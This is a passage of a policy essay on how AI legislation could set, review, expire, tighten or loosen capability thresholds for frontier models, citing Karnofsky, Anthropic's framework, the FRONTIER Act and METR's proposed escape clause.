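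The most relevant of the three options Karnofsky gave legislators is an expert institute with limited powers, which they could strengthen or weaken later depending on how much credibility it earned. This suggests building the trigger in stages. An institute could first publish which tier each model would reach, then gain the power to require testing, and only later the power to stop a release. The drawback is that developers have less reason to correct a bad test while its results have no consequences.

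### If the review does not happen

If a review is missed, a law can either expire or continue unchanged. Suppose the three-tier trigger is due for review after six months and nobody holds it. If the trigger expires, the safeguards that became compulsory at 4.8 months lapse, and the ban that would have followed at eight months never takes effect. A developer that expects the ban would gain a lot by delaying the review a few weeks.

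If the trigger continues, the developer has the opposite incentive. It will press for a review if it thinks 40 hours is too strict, but nobody with much money at stake has a reason to complain if 40 hours is too lenient. A fixed time horizon also covers more models every year as they improve, while increasingly capable models fall below a fixed compute threshold as training becomes more efficient.

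The default can differ by tier. Testing and safeguards should continue, because they impose relatively little burden if they prove unnecessary. A stop on one company's model is much more burdensome, so it could lapse after 90 days unless the assessor confirms the reading. Any time the developer spends withholding evidence should not count toward the 90 days. Anthropic's framework similarly includes the option of a temporary order for imminent dangers, which ends after a set period unless a court upholds it. Emergency orders under the House bill can also lapse, and they must state the conditions for lifting them.

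Expiry can also protect against a bad federal rule. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the Great American AI Act would freeze state laws on AI for three years. States would then regain their powers unless Congress acted again. But at the current rate, three years would bring ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, and during that time no state could correct a federal threshold that was too lenient. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and endorses Amodei's alternative, in which federal law would mainly set a minimum and states could go further in most areas.

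### Rules that move in one direction

A rule that can only be tightened stops a company or a friendly official from removing it just as it begins to matter, which is roughly what happened to Anthropic's commitment to pause. But it makes every false trigger permanent. Officials may be reluctant to tighten a rule they can never loosen, and legislators may set a very lenient first threshold for the same reason.

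The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise the 10^26 threshold, which reduces the number of models covered, but not lower it. The official must take account of gains in algorithmic efficiency, yet those gains are a reason to lower the threshold. If developers keep reaching the frontier with less compute, frontier models could fall below the threshold, and the official could only report the problem. There is a respectable reason for this design, which is to prevent an agency from extending its own reach without a vote in Congress. But it also means that the most likely correction needs a new statute.

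A threshold that can move both ways is better if loosening it is harder than tightening it. The body could tighten the threshold within 30 days on the assessor's evidence, subject to a full review within six months. To loosen it, the body would have to publish new evidence, obtain the assessor's agreement and give several months' notice. This favours strictness, which suits risks of irreversible harm. It is less suitable when the triggered action is burdensome, and people who expect many false triggers will reasonably want the two procedures to be more equal.

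### Correction without an exit

Developers have to take part in revision because they often know the most about a test's faults. They should be able to propose changes and supply evidence, but not make the decision. Any change should apply to every developer, and a looser threshold should not apply to a model that has already crossed the old one. Otherwise a company could lobby for a looser threshold after a bad result. The House bill partly protects against this, since an increase in its thresholds takes effect no sooner than 180 days after publication and affects only later obligations.

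This would be unfair to a harmless model that crossed a badly placed threshold, so the developer needs to be able to appeal separately for that model. The developer might show that cheating inflated the score, or that the model fails a more realistic version of the task. If the assessor agrees, the model is exempt and the threshold stays the same for everyone else. Anthropic's framework adds quick court review and a ban on treating developers differently for reasons unrelated to their models' capabilities or test record.

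If a foreign company has already released an equally dangerous model, stopping a domestic one may achieve little. Painter describes an escape clause that METR proposed for company policies. A developer that considered inaction worse than action could continue, but it would have to tell the authorities that the overall risk was intolerable, press for state intervention, and be open with its employees and the public. In 2025 he thought companies still needed to work out exactly what those duties involved. Under a binding trigger, the testing and safeguards would stay in force, and the regulator would have to decide whether the rival's model really was as dangerous, because a developer deciding for itself could use any rival's release as an excuse.
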